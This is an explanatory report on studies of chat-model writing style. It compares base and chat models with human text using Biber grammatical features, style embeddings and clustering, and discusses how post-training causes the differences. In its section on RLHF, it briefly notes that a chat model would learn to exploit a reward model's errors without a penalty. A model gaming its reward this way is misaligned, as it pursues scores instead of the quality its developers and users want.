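# Whether chat models write in a style apart from base models and humans, and what causes it

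## Base models, chat models and how writing style is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The result is a base model, which few people use directly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on chat models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and converse. This further training is called post-training, and many papers call the resulting model an instruction-tuned model. Post-training is meant to make models useful, but researchers have also asked whether it gives them a writing style distinct from that of base models and people. To find out, they have counted words and grammatical constructions in large collections of text.

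Chat models write differently from base models and humans on most measures, and post-training causes much of the gap. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, had base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 models continue the same human texts. The base versions used most grammatical features at roughly human rates. The chat versions, which were built on those base models, departed much further from human rates. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested seven chat models on five kinds of English, and every model's text differed from human text more than one sample of human text differs from another.

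How far chat models form a single group is less certain. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, compared 11 models and found that the chat models generally cluster together, though Cohere's was close to its non-chat counterpart. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found that most of their 16 models differ from human style in similar ways, but that models from the same company usually fell into different groups. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) argues that each model has something like an idiolect, the personal habits of a single speaker. That chat models write unlike people, that each model's writing varies little, and that the models write like one another are separate claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

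### From base model to chat model

A base model continues whatever text it receives. When Milička and colleagues gave base models the first 500 words of existing texts, the models went on writing. Chat models given the same passages tended to answer questions in them, summarize them or rate them, so the researchers had to instruct the chat models to continue in the same manner and style.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on answers written in the manner the developers want instead of a broad range of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), lists the desired response style among the things this stage teaches, so a change of style is partly intended. Nieth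 and colleagues report about 4 million examples for Apertus, an openly documented model, and over 10 million for Llama 3.3. They also report that the Qwen and Gemma families learned partly from a "teacher" model, which is one way a model could pick up another's habits.

Nobody can write an example answer with the single correct degree of politeness or the one right tone for a condolence letter, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Preference tuning trains on such judgments. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of human ratings, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was also more up to date, more cautious and more conversational. The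 label doesn't record how much each of these qualities mattered, so training on many thousands of such labels can reward a writing style as well as accuracy.

Developers use the labels in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers by how likely raters are to prefer them, and then train the chat model to earn high scores. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its SFT version, because the reward model is imperfect and the chat model would otherwise learn to exploit its errors. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 were trained with SFT and then DPO, according to the overview in Nieth and colleagues.

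Many recent models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, the model attempts mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Nobody judges the prose, but it may still change. The OLMo 32B models went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, with a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, for each step. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used these checkpoints in *Narrative Flattening* to follow one model's fiction through the whole sequence.

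Recent base models may have learned from text that chat models wrote, since the web now holds a great deal of it. Milička and colleagues valued davinci-002, an old base model from OpenAI, for this reason, and compared it to steel from before the first nuclear tests. If newer base models have already picked up some chat-model style, comparing them with their chat versions will understate how much post-training changes style.

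### Style, content and the Biber features

Style is how a text is worded, as opposed to what it is about. For example, these two invented sentences report the same event: "We didn't have enough rooms, so we moved the exam" and "The limited availability of rooms led to the relocation of the examination." The first has a contraction and uses "we" twice, while the second has three abstract nouns and mentions no people. A study of style needs to detect that difference but ignore differences in topic, such as whether a text is about exams or football. To do this, researchers build a parallel corpus, in which each human text has matching model texts written from the same starting point, or choose measures that depend as little as possible on topic. They often do both.

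The measures in widest use here come from the linguist Douglas Biber, who studied how language varies with the situation of its use. His list has 67 grammatical and lexical features. Four of them will come up repeatedly:

- A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or an adjective, such as "development" or "robustness".
- A present participial clause hangs an *-ing* verb on the main clause: "Closing the door, she sat down."
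- An agentless passive leaves out whoever did the thing: "The window was broken."
- A contraction is a shortened form such as "can't".

A program labels every word with its part of speech and grammatical role, then counts each feature using a rule that only approximates the feature's definition. In *R/parse_functions.R*, part of the software package pseudobibeR, a nominalization is any noun that ends in *-tion*, *-ment*, *-ness* or *-ity* and is missing from a list of exceptions, so "growth" and "arrival" are not counted. An *-ing* verb can count as a present participial clause only if it opens the text or follows a punctuation mark. The program converts most counts into rates per 1,000 tokens so that texts of different lengths can be compared. Two features, average word length and the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), are not counts. According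 to the documentation, odd spelling and punctuation make the results unreliable. If the human texts are forum posts and the model texts have clean spelling and punctuation, the program will make most of its errors on the human texts.

More importantly, Biber found that the features rise and fall together. He grouped them into six dimensions, and the one that matters most for chat models runs from involved to informational language. Involved language has contractions, questions, "I" and "you", and verbs of thought such as "believe" and "know". The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* connects these features with interaction and the expression of personal attitudes. Informational language has many nouns and prepositions and longer words. A lecture slide from the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2004) puts face-to-face conversation at the involved end, followed by personal letters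 and interviews, then prepared speeches, fiction and editorials, with academic prose, press reports and official documents at the informational end.

Most of the models that Milička and colleagues tested moved texts toward the informational end. Reinhart and colleagues found the same tendency in individual features. Chat models used nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate and present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times. Chat-model style also differs from official prose in some ways. GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, used agentless passives about half as often as people did. Rallapalli and colleagues found contractions, a mark of involved language, among the five features that their models as a whole overused most.

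Measurements of writing style depend heavily on the kind of text being compared. Biber (2012) argues that average patterns over a general collection of English do not accurately describe any register, meaning a variety of language used in a particular situation. Rallapalli and colleagues found that a model's news article resembled a human news article more than it resembled the same model's poetry. A study that compared chat-model essays with human conversation would find a very large difference, mostly because essays differ from conversation whoever produces them.

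### Style embeddings

The main alternative to counting is a style embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces for each text. Nobody decides beforehand what the numbers stand for. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) explains that the network learns from pairs of texts, and that training makes their lists more similar if the texts are by the same author and less similar if they are by different authors.

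Authors tend to return to the same subjects, so a network can guess that one person wrote two posts about carburettors without learning anything about style. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) addresses this problem. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), it used posts from 100 Reddit forums for training, with the conversation or the forum as a stand-in for topic. When the post by a different author comes from the same conversation, the network can no longer rely on topic to tell the authors apart. *StyleDistance* (2024) adds artificial sentences that keep the content but change the style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* acknowledges that completely separating style from topic may not be possible.

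An embedding can capture habits that no list of features includes. But its numbers are unlabeled, so a researcher can see that two sources differ but not how. Nieth and colleagues chose Biber features largely for that reason, though they admit that 67 features will not cover everything. Li and colleagues chose StyleDistance embeddings, which turn each story into 768 numbers. They caution that networks trained mostly on web prose may exaggerate the distance to literary writing, and they checked their main result on style against simpler surface features.

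### From counts to shift, spread and cluster

With either kind of measure, each text becomes a point in a stylistic space whose coordinates are its style measurements. The table illustrates this with made-up figures for two features. It covers four texts each from human writers, a base model and a chat model. Each text is 2,000 words long, so one with 24 nominalizations has a rate of 12 per 1,000 words.

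| Source (invented) | Nominalizations per 1,000 words in the four texts | Participial clauses per 1,000 words in the same texts | Averages | Averages as z-scores | Shift | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12, 28, 12, 28 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 20 and 2 | 0 and 0 | – | 1.4 |
| Base model | 4, 36, 4, 36 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 20 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Chat model | 40, 48, 40, 48 | 5.5, 5.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 44 and 6 | 3 and 4 | 5 | 0.7 |

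The chat model exceeds the human average by 24 nominalizations and 4 participial clauses. A distance computed from these raw rates would depend almost entirely on nominalizations, because they are more common. Z-scores correct for this. A z-score is a rate minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation, which measures how far human texts typically fall from their own average. The standard deviation here is 8 for nominalizations and 1 for participial clauses, so the chat model's z-scores are (44 − 20) / 8 = 3 and (6 − 2) / 1 = 4. By this measure, the chat model differs more from humans in participial clauses, although they are rarer.

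Nieth and colleagues standardize this way, against human text. Rallapalli and colleagues standardize across all their sources, both human and model, so adding or removing one model changes every source's scores.

The Pythagorean theorem gives the distance as the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. With 67 features, the sum has 67 terms, but the arithmetic is the same. The stylistic shift is this distance together with its direction, so the chat model has a shift of 5 toward more nominalizations and more participial clauses. Spread is how much the texts of one source differ from one another, and the table gives it as the average distance of a source's texts from that source's own average. The chat model's spread is half the human spread.

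The base model's averages match the human averages exactly and its shift is zero, but none of its texts fall within the human range on either feature. Its texts have either hardly any nominalizations or far too many, and these extremes cancel out in the average. A study that reported only averages would find no difference between the base model and humans.

A model can be fairly close to human writing overall and still vary much more in style. Li and colleagues had the OLMo checkpoints continue stories from *The New Yorker* and measured their distance from the human writers with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares whole distributions of texts and not just their averages. The base model was closest, at 0.25 against 0.52 for the final chat model. But the variance of its style from story to story was about six times that of the human writers, while the final chat model's was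 about half theirs. A model can also be far from human language and vary more than people do. The seven chat models that Nieth and colleagues studied tended to vary less than people in four of the five registers, but they varied more in spoken conversation, where they were generally much further from human language than in instructional articles.

A cluster is a set of sources that are nearer to one another than to the rest. If only averages are compared, the invented human writers and base model form a cluster, however much their individual texts differ, and the chat model is outside it. Testing whether chat models cluster with each other requires at least one more chat model. Suppose a second one averages 52 nominalizations and 5 participial clauses. Its z-scores are 4 and 3, which puts it 5 from the human writers and only 1.4 from the chat model in the table, so the two chat models form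 a cluster. If it instead averages 60 and 1, its z-scores are 5 and −1, which puts it 5.1 from the human writers and 5.4 from the other chat model. It is then about as far from the human writers as before, but the two chat models don't form a cluster.

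## Human and model continuations of the same texts

To build parallel corpora, Reinhart and colleagues took roughly the first 1,000 words of each human text, split them in half at a sentence boundary, and gave the first half to six models to continue. The second half served as the human counterpart to the six continuations.

Two of the models were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI offers only as chat models. The other four were the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The base models received only the opening. The chat models also received an instruction to write exactly 500 more words "in the same style, tone, and diction" and a note that the text did not have to end there.

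The researchers ran this procedure on two collections of 12,000 human texts each. The COCA AI Parallel corpus (CAP) has 1,500 texts from each of the eight registers in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which include academic journals, fiction, blogs and subtitles. For copyright reasons, these texts omit ten words in every 200, and the gaps could mislead a program that labels grammar. The researchers therefore built the Human-AI Parallel English corpus (HAP-E) from texts without such gaps: 2,000 each of academic articles, US online news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blog posts, and film and television scripts. However, the fiction in HAP-E is out of copyright and, as Reinhart notes in *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* (2025), typically dates from before the 1930s, so a model that continues an old novel in modern prose will seem to depart from human style.

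Models occasionally refused to continue a text, for instance when it was violent or sexually explicit, and some continuations were unusable because they had fewer than 100 words. When any one model failed on a text, the researchers dropped that text for all of them, which left 8,290 texts in HAP-E and 9,615 in CAP. The losses were uneven across types of text. In HAP-E, 1,721 of the 2,000 podcast transcripts remained, but only 1,099 of the scripts. The remaining texts probably contain less violence and sex than the original 12,000.

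### Grammar and vocabulary

The table gives the rates of nine Biber features in HAP-E. The human column is the rate per 1,000 words in the human continuations, and the other columns are percentages of that rate.

| Feature | Human rate | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o | Llama 8B chat | Llama 70B chat | Llama 8B base | Llama 70B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 481% | 527% | 224% | 261% | 94% | 102% |
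| *That* relatives as subject ("the dog that bit me") | 2.1 | 331% | 263% | 180% | 173% | 64% | 68% |
| Nominalizations | 14.6 | 209% | 214% | 145% | 151% | 88% | 91% |
| Phrasal coordination ("nouns and verbs") | 6.1 | 144% | 194% | 187% | 170% | 92% | 97% |
| Clausal coordination (clauses that open with "and") | 12.4 | 63% | 59% | 141% | 127% | 120% | 116% |
| Downtoners ("barely", "slightly") | 1.9 | 155% | 118% | 60% | 57% | 68% | 73% |
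| Agentless passives | 7.8 | 51% | 53% | 96% | 89% | 101% | 98% |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 63% | 60% | 141% | 139% | 142% | 129% |
| First-person pronouns | 35.3 | 81% | 62% | 111% | 108% | 136% | 127% |

GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations at 2.1 times. In 500 words, that is four or five participial clauses, compared with about one for a person. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Both Llama chat models also overused participial clauses, though by about half as much, while their base models used them at almost exactly the human rate.

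Going by the published percentages, post-training moved the 70B model further from the human rate on about 40 of the 66 features and nearer on just over 20. First-person pronouns, for example, moved nearer, from 127% of the human rate to 108%. But some of the moves away were very large. The Llama base models' rates all lie between 44% and 169% of the human rate, while the chat models' rates run from 8% to 261%. The 8% is for relative clauses like "the man who Sally likes", which are rare in human text too.

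All four chat models overused the features in the first four rows, which Reinhart and colleagues describe as typical of dense, noun-heavy prose. The two companies' models differed on the other five features. The GPT-4o models avoided opening clauses with "and", used few contractions, and used agentless passives at half the human rate. The Llama chat models opened more clauses with "and" than people do, used more contractions, and used passives at close to the human rate. Some of these differences from human writing were present before post-training, since the Llama base models already overused contractions and underused downtoners.

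The differences in vocabulary are larger. Among words that people use more than once per million words, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "tapestry" at 155 times and "intricate" at 119 times. The 8B Llama chat model used "unease" at 101 times the human rate. "Camaraderie" and "palpable" are among the ten most overused words for each of the four chat models. The chat models also swore less than people did, and GPT-4o used several obscenities less than a hundredth as often.

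The base models' lists, by contrast, consist largely of names. The top word for Llama 3 8B is "Deborah", mainly because the model repeated it 308 times in a single document. A few words on the chat models' lists are also accidents. The Llama chat models overused "continuation" because they sometimes began by announcing the continuation of the text. But such accidents cannot explain "camaraderie" or "palpable", which appear across many genres. The Llama base models did not favor these words, so Reinhart and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced the preference.

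In neither family did the larger model imitate the opening more faithfully than the smaller one. GPT-4o was further from people than GPT-4o Mini in its use of participial clauses and phrasal coordination, and the two Llama chat models had similar rates on most features. Nieth and colleagues also found that size did not determine how human a model's language was. In three of their five registers, the closest models were Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, even though they also tested two models with 70 billion. These results suggest that chat style is not just a failure of ability, since larger models are usually better at following instructions and should then have had less of it.

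### How well a program can tell the sources apart

Reinhart and colleagues also tested how well the features together identify a text's source. They trained a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their votes. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a text, such as whether its nominalization rate is above a certain value. They trained the forest on three quarters of the HAP-E documents, then used it to classify each remaining text as written by a human or by a particular one of the six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

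In most of its errors, the forest confused two sizes of the same model (Llama 3 8B and 70B, their two chat versions, or GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini). It did only somewhat better than the 57% that a program would score if it always recognized the human texts and the type of model but guessed the size at random. It rarely confused models with people, labeling 4.2% of the model texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as model-written.

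The researchers then trained a separate forest for each model to distinguish its text from human text. Accuracy within HAP-E was over 98% for the GPT-4o models, about 95% for the Llama chat models and 93% to 94% for the Llama base models. The accuracy for the base models is surprisingly high given that their average rates are so close to human ones. Their text must differ from human text in some way that doesn't show up in the averages.

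Lasso-penalized logistic regression, a simpler classifier than the forests, computes a weighted sum of the features. It can count a high rate of nominalizations as evidence that a model wrote the text, but it can't give that rate more weight when the text also has many contractions. It did almost as well as the forests on the GPT-4o models and reached about 92% on the Llama chat models, but only about 75% on the base models. Reinhart and colleagues infer that the base models differ from human style in how features combine. Texts with extreme rates in both directions, like those of the invented base model in the earlier example, could produce the same result, because a weighted sum cannot single out both very high and very low rates. Repetition like the 308 Deborahs may account for some of it.

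The gap between base and chat models thus depends a lot on the measure. Post-training made Llama much easier to recognize from a weighted sum of features. With random forests, the difference was a point or two within HAP-E, and it could disappear on other texts. Forests trained on HAP-E and applied to CAP reached 94.6% on the 70B base model and 93.5% on its chat version. The base models' average grammar is closer to that of people, but their texts are still easy to tell from human ones.

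The forests transferred well between HAP-E and CAP, which contain text from the same models doing the same task. They did much worse on abstracts of scientific papers. Reinhart and colleagues tested them on real abstracts from arXiv, a server for research papers, and on abstracts that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, had written from the papers' titles. Forests trained on GPT-4o text classified about 71% of the abstracts correctly, and those trained on text from GPT-4o Mini or the Llama chat models classified 58% to 68% correctly. Those trained on base model text got 51% to 52%, where guessing would get 50%.

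This test changed the model, register and task at once, so the cause of the drop in accuracy is unclear. But a random forest trained only on text from humans and a Llama chat model could identify GPT-3.5's abstracts somewhat better than chance. That suggests chat models from different companies share some stylistic features, although at these accuracies the similarity is modest or hard to detect in abstracts.

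### What the Llama pairs isolate

Meta built the chat version of Llama 3 70B from the base model, and both continued the same passages. Any difference in their writing therefore comes from what Meta did after training the base model or from the different prompts the two received. The same comparison is impossible for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its base model. GPT-4o's 5.3-fold overuse of participial clauses could come from its pretraining data, but the Llama results make post-training the more likely source.

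Reinhart and colleagues attribute the difference to "instruction tuning", which in their study covers all of post-training, from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning. The chat models may have copied participial clauses from the example answers, or raters may have preferred answers with more of them. Comparing the two released versions cannot establish which happened. The researchers suggest that human preferences are responsible, whether or not developers intended the result. This is plausible, but they had no checkpoints from between the stages to test it, and Reinhart points out that companies don't disclose the details of this training.

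The study also does not establish how much each model's style varies. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is it human or is it AI*, a news article about the study, Reinhart says that people adapt their writing to the situation while language models "write a certain way". The averages over all of HAP-E do not test this claim, because a model could use twice as many nominalizations as people in every genre and still vary its style between genres as much as they do.

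### Tests of newer models

The six models date from 2024, and the companies have since replaced them several times. Similar differences from human writing also appear outside the unusual task of continuing someone else's text. In their main test, Nieth and colleagues gave chat models only a description of the situation, such as a story prompt from an online forum. The models again overused participial clauses and nominalizations in all five registers, except for the Qwen models in creative writing. Every model also used longer words than people did in every register. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little, though it brought Llama 8B's stories and news reports much closer to human ones.

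Colleagues of Reinhart at Carnegie Mellon have since extended HAP-E. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) used its 1,227 academic texts, with continuations by GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared these with student reports written in 2021 and 2022 for an introductory statistics course, and with articles by professional statisticians. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for weighted sums of features that differ as much as possible between sources and as little as possible within each, correctly identified the source of 99.46% of the test documents. It classified none of the student reports as model text.

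That high figure overstates the role of model style. The models were continuing research articles from many fields, while the students were describing regression models of bicycle rentals or New York housing. The reference groups did not include the human continuations of those research articles, so the method could have succeeded partly by separating different kinds of academic writing. The features that marked the model texts are more informative, because they are largely the familiar ones: long words, participles, nominalizations and adjectives before nouns. Adverbs are an exception, since they marked model text here, but the chat models in the original HAP-E study used fewer of them than people did.

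The same study also compares texts that differ less in genre. The course set the same assignment, with the same four datasets, from 2021 to 2025, so Colando and colleagues could use 1,619 reports to see how student writing changed after ChatGPT appeared. Between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025, the rate of present participles rose by 0.93 standard deviations, average word length by 0.89, adjectives before nouns by 0.50 and nominalizations by 0.41. Agentless passives and "be" as a main verb, which are typical of the professional articles, became rarer. The changes were greatest in the parts of the reports that roughly correspond to the introduction and the discussion.

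Students' vocabulary moved in the same direction. Seventeen verbs were among the 50 most frequent for all four models. The researchers excluded "associate", which has a technical meaning in statistics. Students used each of the other sixteen more often than before, and the increase was statistically significant for ten of them. "Enhance" went from 14 occurrences to 122. "Underscore", which no student had used in the earlier reports, appeared 35 times.

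Nobody recorded which students had used a chat model, and each year's students were different people. But an unrelated cause seems unlikely to have made participles, long words and "underscore" more common at the same time. Their joint rise is indirect evidence that recent chat models still write the way Reinhart and colleagues described. It also means that human texts from after 2022 may no longer be a clean baseline for research, which is why Nieth and colleagues used only human texts from before ChatGPT's release.

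Tone has been less stable than grammar. *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI* (Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown, 2026) extended the corpus to 12 models and used a neural network to score each sentence for 28 categories, such as approval, admiration and neutrality. In academic writing, the network rated 88.6% of the human text as neutral, compared with 65.5% of GPT-4o's and 84.1% of GPT-5 Mini's. The figures for approval were 8.3%, 31.7% and 16.3%, in the same order. GPT-4o's level of admiration was more than five times the human level, while GPT-5 Mini's was slightly below it. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B fell between the two OpenAI models on all three measures.

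These scores come from a network trained on 58,000 Reddit comments, and Mansfield and colleagues acknowledge that it misses the subtle hedging of academic prose. GPT-5 Mini is also smaller than the full GPT-5, so comparing it with GPT-4o mixes a change of generation with a change of size. Even so, the gap is big enough to show that an emotional tone typical of one chat model can largely disappear in another from the same company.

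Punctuation seems to be just as changeable. The blogger John Gruber (2026) quotes a study of current chatbots by *The Economist*, in which only Claude used more em-dashes than human writers and ChatGPT used markedly fewer. However, the chatbots used more words with Latinate suffixes than people did. These words overlap with Biber's nominalizations, since *-tion*, *-ment* and *-ity* all come from Latin.

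*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) is the broadest test of models from 2026. It covers five small Llama and Olmo models and nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. It measures constructions that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading, rather than Biber features. Some of these, such as stacks of three or more nouns, are closely related to the noun-heavy style. Others are new to this literature, such as lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites".

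All nine recent models used more inanimate subjects and more rare word sequences than people did. In conversation, most of them also stacked more nouns and placed grammatically related words farther apart. The human conversations came from film and television subtitles, which are a poor match for typed chat. The essays are a better test because students and models wrote on the same seven assignments. The effects in the essays were generally smaller. The researchers suspect that long exchanges encourage compressed language.

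As a second check, Clark and colleagues had a program translate every sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but tends to make the wording more ordinary. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model probably used it in place of a plainer alternative. Rare word pairs became less common in the text of almost all the recent models. The text of the Llama models changed little, including that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model closely related to the ones in HAP-E. So a chat model can have the chat style of 2024 without this compressed wording.

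The two studies do agree that models underuse relative clauses like "the dog that I saw". In HAP-E, chat models used them at 56% to 66% of the human rate. Clark and colleagues found that recent models also use them less than the translated versions do, but use the shorter form, "the dog I saw", more. Biber's list has no separate feature for the shorter form, so a study that relied on it would detect only the underuse.

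A newer model can write more like people than an older one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on the constructions that make text hard to read.

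## Grouping text sources by stylistic similarity

The Llama pairs show how post-training changed one company's models. Testing whether chat models from different companies write alike requires several model families writing the same kinds of text, and a rule for grouping them by style. Rallapalli and colleagues made such a comparison with 467,985 texts by humans and 11 models. The texts come from *RAID*, a collection that Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) assembled to test programs that detect machine-written text.

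RAID has eight genres: scientific abstracts, book plot summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. The models received only the title of each human text, with no opening to continue and no request to write like a person. Chat models were instructed, for instance, to write the abstract of a paper with a certain title. The other models continued from a line stating that the full text of such an abstract followed.

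Dugan and colleagues also varied the method of choosing each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, say 50% for "the", 30% for "a" and 20% for "his". Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, here "the". Random sampling follows the probabilities, so it takes "his" one time in five. Either method can be combined with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This gives four settings for the six models with public weights. The penalty was not available for the other five models, so they have two settings each. Each human text is therefore matched with 6 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 34 model texts, and 13,371 such sets of 35 texts make up the total.

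### From half a million texts to eight trees

Rallapalli and colleagues counted the 67 Biber features and averaged them for each source in each genre. GPT-4's news articles, for example, became one row of 67 averages, and 12 sources in eight genres gave 96 rows. These averages combine all the sampling settings and don't show how widely the counts varied.

Rallapalli and colleagues standardized the 96 rows and plotted them in two dimensions, where the rows grouped by genre more than by source. Poems and abstracts were far from the middle, while book summaries, news and Wikipedia introductions were close to it. A single tree of all 96 rows would mostly have separated poems from abstracts, so the researchers grouped the 12 sources separately within each genre, after standardizing each feature across those 12.

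Many of the 67 features rise and fall together, so principal component analysis (PCA) can replace them with a smaller number of combined measures, called components. Suppose four sources have these z-scores for nominalizations and word length: (1.2, 0.8), (0.8, 1.2), (−0.8, −1.2) and (−1.2, −0.8). Sources that are high on one feature are also high on the other. PCA replaces the two scores with their sum and their difference (apart from a scaling factor). The sums are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and the differences are 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4. The sum accounts for 96% of the variance, so dropping the difference loses little information. Rallapalli and colleagues kept enough components to account for 95% of the variance, usually six or seven.

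Twelve sources span at most 11 dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane, so reducing 67 features to seven components removes at most four dimensions. PCA leaves the distances between sources almost unchanged. A habit measured by ten features therefore still counts about ten times as much as a habit measured by one, unless the researcher also rescales the components. Rallapalli and colleagues do not mention rescaling them.

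Ward's method then groups the sources by building a tree from the bottom up. Each source starts as its own group. At each step, the method merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the sources and the centers of their groups. Suppose that, on a single scale, human text is at 0, a base model at 3 and two chat models at 9 and 11. Merging the chat models puts their center at 10, 1 away from each, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the total. Merging the human text with the base model would add 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, and merging the base model with the nearer chat model would add 3² + 3² = 18. The chat models therefore merge first. The human text and the base model merge next, and the last step joins the two pairs.

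In this example, the human text and the base model form a group even though they are further apart than the two chat models are, because every source must eventually merge with another source or group. A base model grouped with human text is therefore closer to it than the alternatives were, but not necessarily close.

### Merging the trees

This procedure gave eight trees, one for each genre. Rallapalli and colleagues summarized them in a consensus tree, which keeps the groups that recur. They set the threshold at 40% to make the summary compact. Since 40% of eight is 3.2, a group had to occur in at least four trees and could be absent from the other four.

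A threshold above one half ensures that the groups in the consensus cannot contradict each other, because two groups that each occur in more than half of the trees must occur together in at least one. A threshold of four trees out of eight does not ensure this. For example, Mistral's chat model could pair with Llama in four genres and with MPT's chat model in the other four, and no tree can contain both pairs. A drawing of the consensus would have to leave out one pair, and the reader would not know it was missing.

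The manual for a similar program, EMBOSS's *fconsense*, advises against thresholds at or below 50% because they can admit incompatible groups. In its sample data of nine trees, the item H pairs with J in four trees and with D in three, so a threshold of one third would admit both pairs. *Concensus Trees*, Paradis's documentation for the R function that Rallapalli and colleagues cite, allows only thresholds between 0.5 and 1.

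A default setting of the same function could also mislead. According to Paradis, current versions treat the trees as unrooted, so they ignore the order of the mergers and record only how each branch divides the sources into two sides. Suppose that human text merges with a base model, then one chat model joins them, and then another. The unrooted tree has a branch with the human text and the base model on one side and both chat models on the other, so the chat models look like a cluster even though they never merged with each other. Rallapalli and colleagues do not state which setting they used.

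### Which models grouped together

In the eight trees, human text was often grouped with base models. This agrees with what Reinhart and colleagues found for Llama, although the task and most of the models were different. Rallapalli and colleagues also conclude that the chat models tend to cluster together, and they attribute this to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. However, none of the groups they describe (GPT-4 with ChatGPT, Cohere with Cohere-Chat, and Mistral with GPT-2 and MPT) contains chat models from two different companies.

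The exact versions of the models, which Dugan and colleagues list, make the groups easier to interpret.

| Source | Version | Label in RAID | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL, 2019 | Not chat | Base model |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, 2023 | Not chat | Base model |
| Mistral-Chat | Mistral 7B Instruct, 2023 | Chat | Chat version of Mistral |
| MPT | MPT-30B, 2023 | Not chat | Base model |
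| MPT-Chat | MPT-30B-Chat, 2023 | Chat | Chat version of MPT |
| Llama | Llama 2 70B Chat, 2023 | Chat | Chat model without its base version |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | Chat | Chat model without its base version |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, 2023 | Chat | Chat model without its base version |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 or 003, 2022 | Not chat | Instruction-tuned model |
| Cohere | command, 2023 | Not chat | Same model as Cohere-Chat |
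| Cohere-Chat | command, 2023 | Chat | Same model as Cohere |

Cohere and Cohere-Chat are the same model, command, which Dugan and colleagues accessed through two interfaces. Their similarity is therefore expected and isn't evidence about the effects of post-training. GPT-3 is not a base model either. Dugan and colleagues identify it as text-davinci-002 in one place and text-davinci-003 in another. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI trained 002 with a form of supervised fine-tuning and 003 with RLHF.

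That leaves GPT-2, Mistral and MPT as the only clear base models, and these three grouped together. They form the only group the researchers describe that includes models from different companies. GPT-4 and ChatGPT are both chat models, but OpenAI made both. The claim about chat models would therefore have to rest on how Llama, Mistral-Chat and MPT-Chat merged with each other and with OpenAI's models, and Rallapalli and colleagues do not report in how many genres that happened.

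Only Mistral and MPT appear in both base and chat versions. *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes fine-tuning the chat version on public instruction datasets and describes no preference tuning. Databricks' *MPT-30B* says MPT-Chat was also fine-tuned, on a large collection of chat datasets. These two pairs therefore can't show that reinforcement learning pushes models toward a common style. Hugging Face's model card, *MPT-30B-Chat*, lists ShareGPT-Vicuna among the training data. ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, so if MPT-Chat writes like ChatGPT, it may have learned the style from those conversations.

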